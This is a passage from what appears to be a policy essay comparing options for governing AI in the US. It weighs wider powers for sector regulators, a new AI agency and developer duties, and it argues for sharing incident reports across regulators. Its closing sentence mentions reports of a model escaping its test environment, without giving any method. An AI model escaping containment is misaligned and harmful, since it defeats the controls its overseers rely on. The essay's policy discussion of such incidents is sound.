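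This proposal keeps decisions with people who know the field and doesn't require Congress to predict every use. It would have helped in employment, where the regulator's main problem is detecting a pattern. But it works only where an agency already oversees the field, so it leaves out general chatbots and developers' own tests. Wider powers also don't help if the agency's leaders choose not to use them.

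### A new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart think American privacy law shows the gaps that form when Congress covers one sector at a time. In 1973 a government committee proposed general principles for handling personal data, and the following year Congress applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws in response to scandals. One protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet created companies that collected data on everything, no sector's law covered them, and the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices.

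General-purpose AI companies resemble those internet companies more than they resemble banks or device makers, so the comparison is strong. A new agency could write rules for assistants that apply to conversations on any subject, and could order a developer to fix a shared fault. It could also hire one team of specialists, whereas Engler's plan would need specialists in every agency.

Ramzanali and Lenhart use FINRA to show how much public authority such bodies need. FINRA works only because it is backed by almost a century of securities law and answers to the SEC. An AI equivalent without a public agency behind it would have little to enforce.

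The main risk of creating a new agency is political. The White House opposes the idea, and the president could direct the agency's priorities as he has directed the EEOC's. The agency would also take years to build, and for some of that time it would compete with the FDA and bank regulators for scarce experts. Legislators could reduce the danger of a single bad judgement by letting the sector regulators keep their own powers.

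### Developer duties beside sector rules

The last design keeps sector law as it is and adds duties for developers, as the EU has done and Ritchie recommends for Britain. It handles shared faults and testing incidents better than wider agency powers do, because the duty falls on the company that can act on them. Existing regulators can handle almost everything else.

Sector regulators and the body that oversees AI developers need to share information with each other. A bank examiner who finds that a chatbot misreads negatives should be able to tell that body, which should then warn the medical regulator. Separate reporting channels could easily prevent this. Under SB 53, for example, incident reports go to California's emergency office, and a hospital regulator has no right to see them. Companies will want strict confidentiality, which is partly justified, because a detailed report on how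 a model escaped its test environment might help somebody repeat the attack.
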